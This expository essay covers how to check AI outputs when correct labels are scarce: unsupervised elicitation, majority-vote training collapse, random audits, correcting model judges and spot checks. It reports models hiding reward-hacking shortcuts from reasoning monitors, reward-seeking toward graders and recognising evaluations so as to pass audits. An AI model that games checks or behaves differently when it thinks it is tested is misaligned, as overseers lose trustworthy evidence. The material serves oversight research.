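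They also built a task that the method would fail. The "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than chance because the model's idea of a good poem doesn't involve the sun. A summary from Anthropic adds that ICM does not work on long inputs, since the model has to read many labelled examples at once. Wen and colleagues note that people still need to confirm that the model has understood a concept as intended.

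*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) then examined the method's components. Showing a model a few examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the performance gap between giving it no examples and giving it many correctly labelled ones. Much of ICM's gain therefore probably comes from showing the model what kind of task it faces. Reusing the model's own predictions as examples, and removing contradictions, closed 83% to 100% of the gap.

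They also found that correct labels had leaked into the TruthfulQA result. One question asks for the biggest European city that is not a seat of national government, and four of the false answers are London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The consistency rule used the answer key to require the same label for all four, so a model that could reject one also got the other three right. Part of the 90.9% therefore came from an unintended external anchor.

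When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published ICM code on Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, slightly worse than a coin toss. Someone without correct labels would not have known when to stop. When the training set grew from about 2,000 items to about 30,000, accuracy rose by roughly ten points with correct labels, while the simpler label-free methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed to between 50% and 55%.

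### When something other than truth fits together

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, a theoretical paper from 2026, helps explain why these methods work. It treats coherence as the probability the pretrained model assigns to a set of answers taken together, and proves that seeking coherence succeeds if the model already closely approximates the process that produced the data. A model that has learned arithmetic can predict from a few sums marked right or wrong how someone would mark the rest, and hardly any other way of dividing the sums would be as predictable. But a model trained on a lot of political text can predict party loyalties just as well, so the most coherent answers may follow a party line rather than the truth.

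Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this by adding features that a method might pick up instead of truth. The methods they tested included CCS and reusing a model's own predictions, but not ICM. In one test, each maths problem came with a right and a wrong solution, and the prompt said that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Adding exclamation marks and question marks lowered their accuracy by less than five points, and changing the tense lowered it by less than two.

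Another test used political statements from a fact-checking site. The prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct, but nearly every method produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than they matched the facts. A user who saw only those labels would find them consistent.

The methods also had trouble in two tests that added no rival feature. When at least 99% of the computer commands in the training set were harmless, no method trained on them ranked a malicious sequence above a harmless one more than 75% of the time. A probe trained on correct labels from an unrelated task, comparing the sizes of numbers, reached 87% with the larger of two models but only 67% with the smaller. When Canavan and colleagues mixed political opinions with maths solutions, the methods' predictions were about as confident for the opinions as for the maths.

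### Rewarding the majority answer

A developer can use agreement as a reward during training instead of searching for good labels once. *TTRL* (Zuo and colleagues, 2025) introduced *test-time reinforcement learning*, in which a model answers each question many times. Answers that match the most common one get a reward of 1, the others get 0, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students, from 12.9% to 40.2%. The model had trained on the competition's questions without their answers.

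Majority voting at answer time suggests where such gains come from. In the invented 100-question test from the discussion of voting, the model's most common answer was right on 70 questions and wrong on 30. The table shows the effect of five rounds of training if each round doubles the odds of the most common answer.

| | Before | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of a single answer | 51% | 69% |
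| Accuracy of a vote over many answers | 70% | 70% |
| Share of the leading answer where it is right | 60% | 98% |
| Share of the leading answer where it is wrong | 50% | 97% |

The training helps anyone who asks the model only once, because each answer is now nearly as accurate as a vote. But answers are nearly unanimous on both the 70 questions and the 30, so agreement no longer distinguishes the two groups. On the 30, the chance of a right answer has dropped from 30% to about 2%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, in general, this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right.

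When a model's errors are scattered, most of the rewards can be correct even if the vote is wrong. Suppose the right answer has a 10% share, the leading wrong one has 16%, and the other 74% of the answers are all different. The reward correctly gives 0 to that 74%, so only about a quarter of the rewards are wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) tries to explain when such rewards can replace verified ones, and describes when label-free training works as an open question. It also cites studies in which scores rose because of meaningless rewards or because the model had already seen the test questions, so a higher score alone does not prove that agreement taught the model anything.

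In the table, each question trains separately. A real model shares its weights across all questions, so it can learn to give the same final answer to everything, which earns the full reward every time. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat and colleagues (2025) found that majority-vote training improved accuracy at first, but that prolonged training could make the model collapse into confident, uniform answers with very low accuracy.

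Reading the model's reasoning may not reveal the collapse. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that the reasoning stayed largely orderly while the model put a wrong but consistent answer in the final-answer box. The collapsed model also did about as well as before on programming and general knowledge, so tests in those subjects would not have exposed the problem either.

How often this happens depends on the model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only a model specialised in mathematics stayed stable under prolonged majority-vote training. When a general model trained on science questions, its reward rose sharply and then its performance fell. Training with a reward based on the model's own confidence did worse, and eventually collapsed even for the mathematical model. The models were small, at about 1.5 billion parameters, so the failure rate may differ for today's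 largest ones.

One remedy is to use evidence from outside the vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks candidate answers with an external tool before they set the reward, which can overturn a popular wrong answer. This works only where such a tool exists.

### Penalising what a model writes

Developers also compare what a model does with what it writes while it works. Many models reason in text before they answer, and that text sometimes includes a plan to take a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. A monitor can look for such plans, but only as long as training doesn't penalize the model for writing them down.

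Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning. According to the passage Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with cheating appeared 61% less often in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

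If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Someone counting suspicious words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, when by this estimate it had risen by about a quarter.

This was a single run that Google analysed afterwards, rather than a planned experiment. But in a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused the drop.

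A model can also learn to do whatever earns a high grade, instead of learning to pass one particular check. This is hard to measure because graders usually reward what users want. If developers teach a model that its grader rewards a certain style of code and the model adopts that style, it may be seeking a high grade, or it may assume that users want that style too.

Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two explanations. They trained models on invented documents in which the grader wanted one thing and the users or developers wanted another, then observed which side the models took. They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training. The later versions sided with the grader more often.

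Adding more kinds of task to the training may not prevent this. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during such training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. A model that seeks reward could pass many different checks for that same reason, so its passes would not be independent evidence.

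### Telling recovery from collapse

The most direct test is to compare the system's answers with a small set of correct labels that were not used in training. The labels should cover the same kind of question as the real work, including hard ones, since methods that do well on school mathematics can fail on political claims. If the developer also uses these labels to decide when to stop training, as would have been needed with ICM on Alpaca, where performance rose and then fell, they become part of the optimisation. A second set, used only once at the end, avoids this problem.

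Planting a rival feature requires no correct labels. The developer adds an irrelevant feature, such as a remark that the user agrees with the answer, to a random half of the items and counts how often the method's labels match it. With 400 items, labels that ignore the remark will usually match it between 45% and 55% of the time. A 70% match means the method is following the remark to a considerable extent. Passing this test when the planted feature is extra punctuation gives little assurance, because the more prominent features caused most of the harm in Canavan and colleagues' tests. It makes more sense to plant the feature that would be most harmful if the method followed it.

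During training, accuracy on the labelled questions is worth plotting on the same graph as agreement. If both rise, the model is probably making better use of what it already knows. If agreement keeps rising while accuracy levels off or falls, further training is adding confidence without adding correct answers. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks two more figures for each question, neither of which needs labels: the share of samples that give the most common answer, and how often that answer has changed in recent steps. When the share is high and the answer has not changed recently, the model has settled on that answer, so the question is a good one to check by hand before training continues.

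The crudest collapse is the easiest to spot, by listing the most common final answers across all questions. If a model answers "1" to a third of a varied set of mathematics problems, something has clearly gone wrong, even without an answer key to check against. To guard against shortcuts, developers can examine the finished code as well as the reasoning, and keep at least one way of detecting cheating out of the reward.

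## Choosing external evidence and deciding how much is needed

A cheating detector that developers keep out of the reward is useful because training cannot teach the model to satisfy it. External anchors work for the same reason, and election officials have worked out in detail how to use them. When software counts paper ballots, people can recount some of them by hand. *Auditing Australian Senate Ballots* (2016) defines *software independence* to mean that an undetected error in the software cannot cause an undetectable error in the outcome.

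Paper ballots are good external evidence for checking a software vote count. A bug in the counting software cannot change the marks on the paper, so the count and the ballots have separate sources of error. Voters marked the ballots before anyone knew the result. The company that wrote the software doesn't store the ballots or choose which ones officials recount, so it can't influence the evidence.

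Evidence about AI systems often lacks one of these properties. A second model may make the same mistakes as the first. An agent that writes its tests after finishing a program will tend to test what the program already does, and it may also be able to edit the test files. Some evidence, such as user complaints, can only arrive after the result, so someone should decide in advance what to measure and what counts as a failure. Otherwise, the producer can later decide that the worst complaints don't count.

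### Matching the evidence to the doubt

| External anchor | Doubt it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that someone other than the producer wrote or vetted beforehand | Does the specification match the intent? | The person who vetted it missed the same thing as the user |
| Known-answer tests | Does the program, or its specification, allow wrong outputs? | Inputs that nobody tried |
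| An independent second implementation | Does the program or checker have a bug, or misread a standard? | Mistakes that both teams made |
| A blind expert audit of a random sample | How often are the results wrong? | Rare faults, and faults that experts cannot see |
| Measured outcomes in use | Do the assumptions about the world hold? | Harm that happens before anyone measures it |

In a blind audit, the expert doesn't know who or what produced the item, or what verdict an AI judge gave it.

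Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had examined before there was a proof, is an example of the anchor in the first row. The faulty FrodoKEM encoder passed known-answer tests at the smallest size, so these tests need to cover the range of real use.

Suppose an AI system has written a payroll program along with its specification and proof. Last year's payslips are a good set of known answers, because accountants calculated them without the program and employees had a reason to complain about mistakes. But they can't show whether the program correctly applies a tax rule that took effect this year. To check that, the company needs someone to read the new rule and work out a few cases by hand.

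### Who checks the anchor?

Any anchor can also be wrong. *New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits* (2023) lists the assumptions behind an election audit. The paper ballots must reflect what voters wanted, so voters have to read any ballot that a machine prints for them, and nobody may alter the ballots afterwards. The sample of ballots must be truly random, and officials must know how many ballots there are. The *regress objection* is that if somebody has to check all this, somebody else may have to check that person, and so on without end.

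An uncertain anchor is still useful if it catches some of the errors that earlier checks missed. Suppose a system produces 100 wrong results and a consistency check catches 90. A second consistency check with the same blind spots catches the same 90 and none of the remaining 10. An expert who notices only half of all errors, whatever their kind, finds about 5 of those 10. The expert is therefore far more useful here than the second check, despite being much less accurate. Similarly, in the calculation about witnesses, another report added evidence only if it was not a copy.

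The questions in this regress also tend to get easier. Election officials carry out *compliance audits*, which *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) describes as checks on whether the paper trail is trustworthy. They compare the number of ballots with the records of who voted, and examine the ballots' physical security and the logs of who handled them. It is easier to find out whether a ballot box stayed sealed than whether a large program counted correctly. If the compliance audit fails, recounting the paper cannot give convincing evidence of who won.

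People can also measure how often an anchor fails, for instance by secretly adding known faults to an expert's workload and counting how many the expert finds. If an anchor and a result disagree, either may be wrong, as with the reference contracts for Rust programs. How far to continue checking depends on how much harm a mistake would do. An election may justify auditing the auditors, which would be unnecessary for a mailing list.

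### How many clean audits are enough

Suppose an expert audits $n$ items, chosen at random from a large number, and finds no faults. If the true fault rate is $p$, the probability of this is $(1-p)^n$. The largest fault rate that would still produce a clean audit at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\log(1-p) = \log 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\log(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. This is the *rule of three*. For a limit of 1%, the exact calculation is

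$$n \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log 0.99} \approx 298.1,$$

so the expert needs 299 clean audits. Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* gives the same number for pass-or-fail tests in industry.

| Fault rate to rule out | Clean audits for 95% confidence | Clean audits for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The sample size needed hardly depends on the total number of items, provided the sample is a small part of them. "95% confidence" means that a producer with a fault rate of 1% or more would pass the audit less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below 1% is a different quantity, which also depends on what people knew before the audit. A rate just under 1% still means almost 10,000 faults in a million items.

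An auditor who finds one fault may want to continue. A plan that allows one fault needs 473 items for the same 1% limit. But if the auditor plans for 299 items and extends the audit to 473 after finding a fault, a producer with a 1% fault rate gets two chances to pass. Its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%, so the auditor should choose the plan before starting.

The calculation also assumes that the expert notices every fault. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to medical evidence, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before accepting that a drug caused none. If a test with planted faults shows that the expert notices only 60% of them, then 299 clean audits limit the rate of faults the expert would notice to 1% and the rate of all faults to about 1.7%. Faults of a kind that the expert never notices could still occur at any rate.

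### When the producer recognises the audit

The calculation fails if the producer can tell which items will be audited. The US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes software that Volkswagen put in about 590,000 diesel cars. The software detected emissions tests and turned on the full emissions controls only during them. The cars met the standard in the laboratory, but in normal driving they emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the permitted level. More laboratory tests would have given the same result, but measuring emissions on the road would have exposed the difference.

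Suppose a producer makes faults in 5% of its ordinary work and none in work it recognises as part of an audit. If it never recognises an audit, its chance of getting through 299 audited items without a fault is about one in 4.6 million. If it recognises 95% of the audited items, the fault rate in the sample drops to 0.25% and its chance rises to 47%, although its ordinary work is no better.

AI models can often recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of evaluations and of real use, and asked which were which. They measured how often a model rated a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model in each of the three commercial families did best, so today's models may well do better. Li and colleagues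 asked the models directly, and did not measure whether a model considers unprompted that it might be in a test, or behaves differently as a result.

The simplest protection is to audit work from real use and to choose the sample only after the work is finished. Election audits do this. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018) recommends generating the random numbers after officials publish the results, so that anyone who has manipulated the results doesn't know which ballots will be audited. According to *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018), Colorado rolls a ten-sided die 20 times in a public ceremony and uses a published formula to select the sample from those digits. This keeps the sample unpredictable before the ceremony and lets anyone repeat the calculation afterwards.

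A company can do the same with private data. It first publishes a digital fingerprint $S$ of all the items, which reveals nothing useful about them but would change if anyone altered one. It then waits for a random number $R$ from a public source and calculates

$$\text{seed} = \text{Hash}(S \,\|\, R),$$

which means joining $S$ and $R$ and scrambling them with a standard function that anyone can rerun. The seed determines which items the auditor examines. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) builds a system along these lines and adds independent timestamps. These matter because a company could otherwise prepare many versions of its data and show the auditor only the one with a lucky sample. Outsiders still need to know how many versions it registered.

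This order prevents a producer from preparing specifically for the audited items. It does not protect against an AI system that behaves well while it expects audits and changes later, so the audits have to continue for as long as people use the system.

### Correcting a model judge with hand labels

Experts can check hundreds of items, while a model judge can check thousands but makes more mistakes. *Prediction-powered inference* combines the two by using the experts' labels to estimate the judge's bias and then subtracting it. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives the general method, which needs only basic arithmetic for a pass rate.

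Suppose a judge passes 90% of 10,000 answers. Experts check another 400 answers, drawn at random from the same source, and the judge grades these too. It wrongly passes 60 and wrongly fails 8. Its pass rate on the 400 is therefore too high by 52 answers, or 13 percentage points, and the corrected rate is

$$0.90 - \frac{60 - 8}{400} = 0.90 - 0.13 = 0.77.$$

To find the uncertainty, score each of the judge's mistakes: +1 for a wrong pass, −1 for a wrong fail and 0 if the judge was right. The average score is 0.13. The average of the squared scores is 68/400, or 0.17, so the variance is $0.17 - 0.13^2 = 0.1531$. The judge's verdicts on the 10,000 answers have a variance of $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. The two samples are independent, so their contributions add up:

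$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.1531}{400} + \frac{0.09}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.039.$$

The factor 1.96 gives 95% confidence. The corrected rate is 77%, give or take 3.9 percentage points.

For comparison, suppose the judge also passed 90% of the 400, which is 360 answers. Of these, 300 were good, and adding the 8 good answers that it failed gives 308, or 77%. The experts' labels alone therefore give the same estimate, with an uncertainty of

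$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.77 \times 0.23}{400}} \approx 0.041,$$

or 4.1 points. The 10,000 verdicts narrowed the range by only 0.2 points, which is about what 50 more hand-checked answers would have done. But without the hand labels, the judge's score would have been 90%, give or take 0.6 points. That looks very precise and is 13 points too high.

The method requires the 400 answers to be a random sample of the same kind of work as the 10,000, and the judge must not have learned from those 400 labels. If the judge is poor, the method can do worse than the hand labels alone, but giving the judge less weight avoids this. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased at any weight fixed in advance, even if the judge is biased. In the example, the best weight is about 0.61, which reduces the uncertainty to 3.7 points.

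Another method uses the judge's two error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, write $q_1$ for the share of good answers that the judge passes and $q_0$ for the share of bad ones that it fails. If the judge passes a share $p$ of all answers, the corrected rate is

$$\frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

In the example, $q_1$ is 300/308 and $q_0$ is 32/92, which again gives 77%. However, the uncertainty is about 8 points, because dividing by 0.32 magnifies every error. The advantage is that the hand-checked answers can contain a different share of good ones from the rest, as long as the judge's two error rates are the same in both groups.

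A judge's error rates can differ widely between the models it grades, so a fair comparison needs hand labels for each model. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, and the denominator, $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. A value of zero would mean that the judge's verdicts were unrelated to whether the answers were right. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, reusing the same error rates across models led to the confident conclusion that the worse model was better.

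Such a comparison also needs more labels than an estimate for one model. If the estimates for two models come from separate samples and each has an uncertainty of 3.9 points, the difference between them has an uncertainty of about 5.5 points. A three-point lead would then be weak evidence that one model is better. Grading both models on the same questions usually reduces this uncertainty. Halving it by adding hand labels takes about four times as many.

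### The most that a model judge can save

A better judge would save more labels, but there is a limit. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, its verdicts can at most halve the number of hand labels needed for a given precision. This is true however many verdicts the judge provides. The theorem has several conditions:

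- The true grades and the judge's verdicts are both simply pass or fail.
- The items are a random sample, and the experts label a random part of them.
- The method is unbiased and uses only the grades and verdicts, ignoring the content of the items.
- The judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model's answers are.

Under the first three conditions, the best possible method makes each hand label worth at most

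$$\frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}$$

labels, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true grades. The last condition keeps $\rho^2$ at or below one half, so the limit is two.

Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and the judge makes 100 mistakes. The judge is most useful if it fails all 100 bad answers and its 100 mistakes are all good answers that it wrongly fails. Even then, half of its 200 "fail" verdicts are wrong, and $\rho^2 = 0.44$, so 100 hand labels are worth at most 180. More generally, if the judge makes as many mistakes as the model, it can multiply the value of the hand labels by at most twice the model's true score. This limit approaches two as the model approaches a perfect score.

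The judge in the example of 10,000 answers was right 83% of the time, more often than the model's 77%, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. But nearly all its mistakes were passing wrong answers, which made it less useful than its accuracy suggests. Its $\rho^2$ is 0.20, so even an unlimited number of verdicts could make the 400 labels only as informative as about 500.

A high agreement rate alone therefore shows very little. If a model is right 90% of the time, a "judge" that passes 90% of its answers at random will agree with the truth 82% of the time and get the model's average score right, but its verdicts do not reduce the number of labels needed.

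In tests on two benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues found that the limit stayed below two except when leading models judged a far weaker one. The saving can be larger when judging is easier than doing the task. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four. An AI developer can try to make judging easier, for example by asking for a program's output on a known case instead of an opinion about its code. For the newest models on hard tasks, where nobody has a more accurate judge, the developer should plan on needing roughly as many expert labels as before.

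### Spot checks compared with rewards for agreement

When people or AI agents do the grading, they also need a reason to do it carefully. One approach, *peer prediction*, rewards graders based on how their reports compare with other graders' reports, often for agreeing. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) studied this with students who grade one another's essays. Students can agree without reading the essays if they all grade by length, and a scheme based only on their reports can't distinguish this from agreement about quality. The paper proved that no such scheme can guarantee that careful grading earns the highest reward, unless its designer knows in advance how the reports should vary.

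Their alternative is simpler. A teaching assistant grades a few essays, chosen at random, and rewards students for matching those grades. For all other essays, students get a fixed reward. If $c$ is the cost of reading an essay properly, careful grading pays when the probability $p$ of a spot check satisfies

$$p \ge \frac{c}{\text{reward expected from careful grading} - \text{reward expected from lazy grading}},$$

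where both rewards are those for an essay that the assistant checks.

Here is an example with invented figures. Students grade each essay pass or fail, and a student earns 10 points when their grade on a checked essay matches the assistant's. Reading an essay takes effort worth 1 point to the student. A careful grade matches the assistant's 80% of the time, and a grade based on length matches it 50% of the time, so a checked essay earns an average of 8 points with careful grading and 5 with grading by length. For careful grading to be worth the effort, the assistant needs to check at least $1/(8-5)$, or a third, of the essays.

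Now replace the fixed reward with 10 points for agreeing with another student. If everyone else grades by length, a lazy student always agrees with them and a careful one agrees half the time. Careful grading then pays only if

$$8p + 5(1-p) - 1 \ge 5p + 10(1-p),$$

which requires the assistant to check at least 75% of the essays. The reward for agreement works against the spot checks.

Gao and colleagues proved that spot checks with a fixed reward never need more checking than any of the peer-prediction schemes they examined, when those schemes also include spot checks. Spot checks with a fixed reward also give a stronger incentive, since grading carefully is a student's best choice whatever the other students do. The result assumes that graders respond to rewards, that the teaching assistant's grades are unbiased, though they may be noisy, and that rewards cost nothing, as with course credit.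 The theorem is about people choosing how much effort to make, so it does not directly predict what happens when a developer trains a model. But majority-vote training has the same weakness as peer prediction, because it also rewards agreement.

### Three short procedures

For an AI-written proof:

1. Have someone who did not produce the proof write or vet the formal statement and any new definitions, preferably before a proof exists.
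2. Test the definitions on facts from the older literature, and the statement on small cases such as 0 and 1.
3. Compile a clean copy on a machine the producer does not control. Compare the proved statement with the vetted one, and list the axioms.
4. Run a second kernel, with both kernels up to date.
5. Announce the theorem that passed, with its conditions, and name any results in the paper that the code does not cover.

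A random audit of the proof's steps would add little, because the kernel already checks every step. The expert's time is better spent reviewing the statement.

For a verified program:

1. Before reading the specification, write down several inputs with right and wrong outputs. Confirm that the specification accepts the right ones and rejects the wrong ones.
2. Replace the program with one that returns a default value. If it still verifies, repair the specification unless that output is acceptable.
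3. Run published known-answer tests at every size and setting that people will use, and connect the program to an independent implementation if there is one.
4. Compare outputs on a random sample of real inputs. If a trusted older program can supply the answers, 2,995 comparisons cost little and can rule out a fault rate of 0.1%.
5. List the assumptions behind the proof, and record failures once people use the program.

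Step 4 limits how often the program fails on ordinary inputs, but not on inputs that an attacker chooses.

For a benchmark that a model judges:

1. Fix the items, the scoring rule and the number of hand labels. Run an agent that does nothing, to see how many points it gets.
2. Collect all the answers and the judge's verdicts, publish a fingerprint of them, and only then draw the random sample.
3. Have experts label the sample without seeing the verdicts or the models' names. Give some items to two experts to find out how often they disagree.
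4. Correct each model's score with labels for that model's own answers.
5. Report the judge's raw score, the corrected score with its uncertainty, and the number of wrong passes and wrong fails.

With 400 labels per model, the last step will often show that the top few models are too close to rank.

### Where no person can judge the result

All of these calculations depend on someone being able to recognise a right answer, even if they can't produce or follow it. People could rely on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without reading it if a proof checker's kernel had verified it. But no kernel can check whether an AI system's economic plan will work over 20 years, or whether its advice on training a more capable successor is safe. If experts cannot tell good advice from bad, 299 clean audits show only that the advice looked good to them.

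Part of such a result may still be checkable. An expert can verify the data behind an economic plan and ask for predictions about the next six months. Consistency checks can expose contradictions. Developers can also test the system on questions whose answers they have kept from it, but they must then assume that its accuracy carries over to questions nobody can answer. No random sample can test that assumption, because those questions have no known answers to compare against. The assumption has already failed in a milder case, when the Center for AI Safety's judge overrated newer models.

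In these cases, people can limit what depends on the answer. A city could try an AI system's traffic plan in one district for three months and keep the old signal timings ready to restore. The trial would show whether journeys got longer or accidents increased in that district. It could not show what happens when every district changes at once, or after drivers have had two years to adapt. The city would therefore have to extend the plan in stages and keep measuring.
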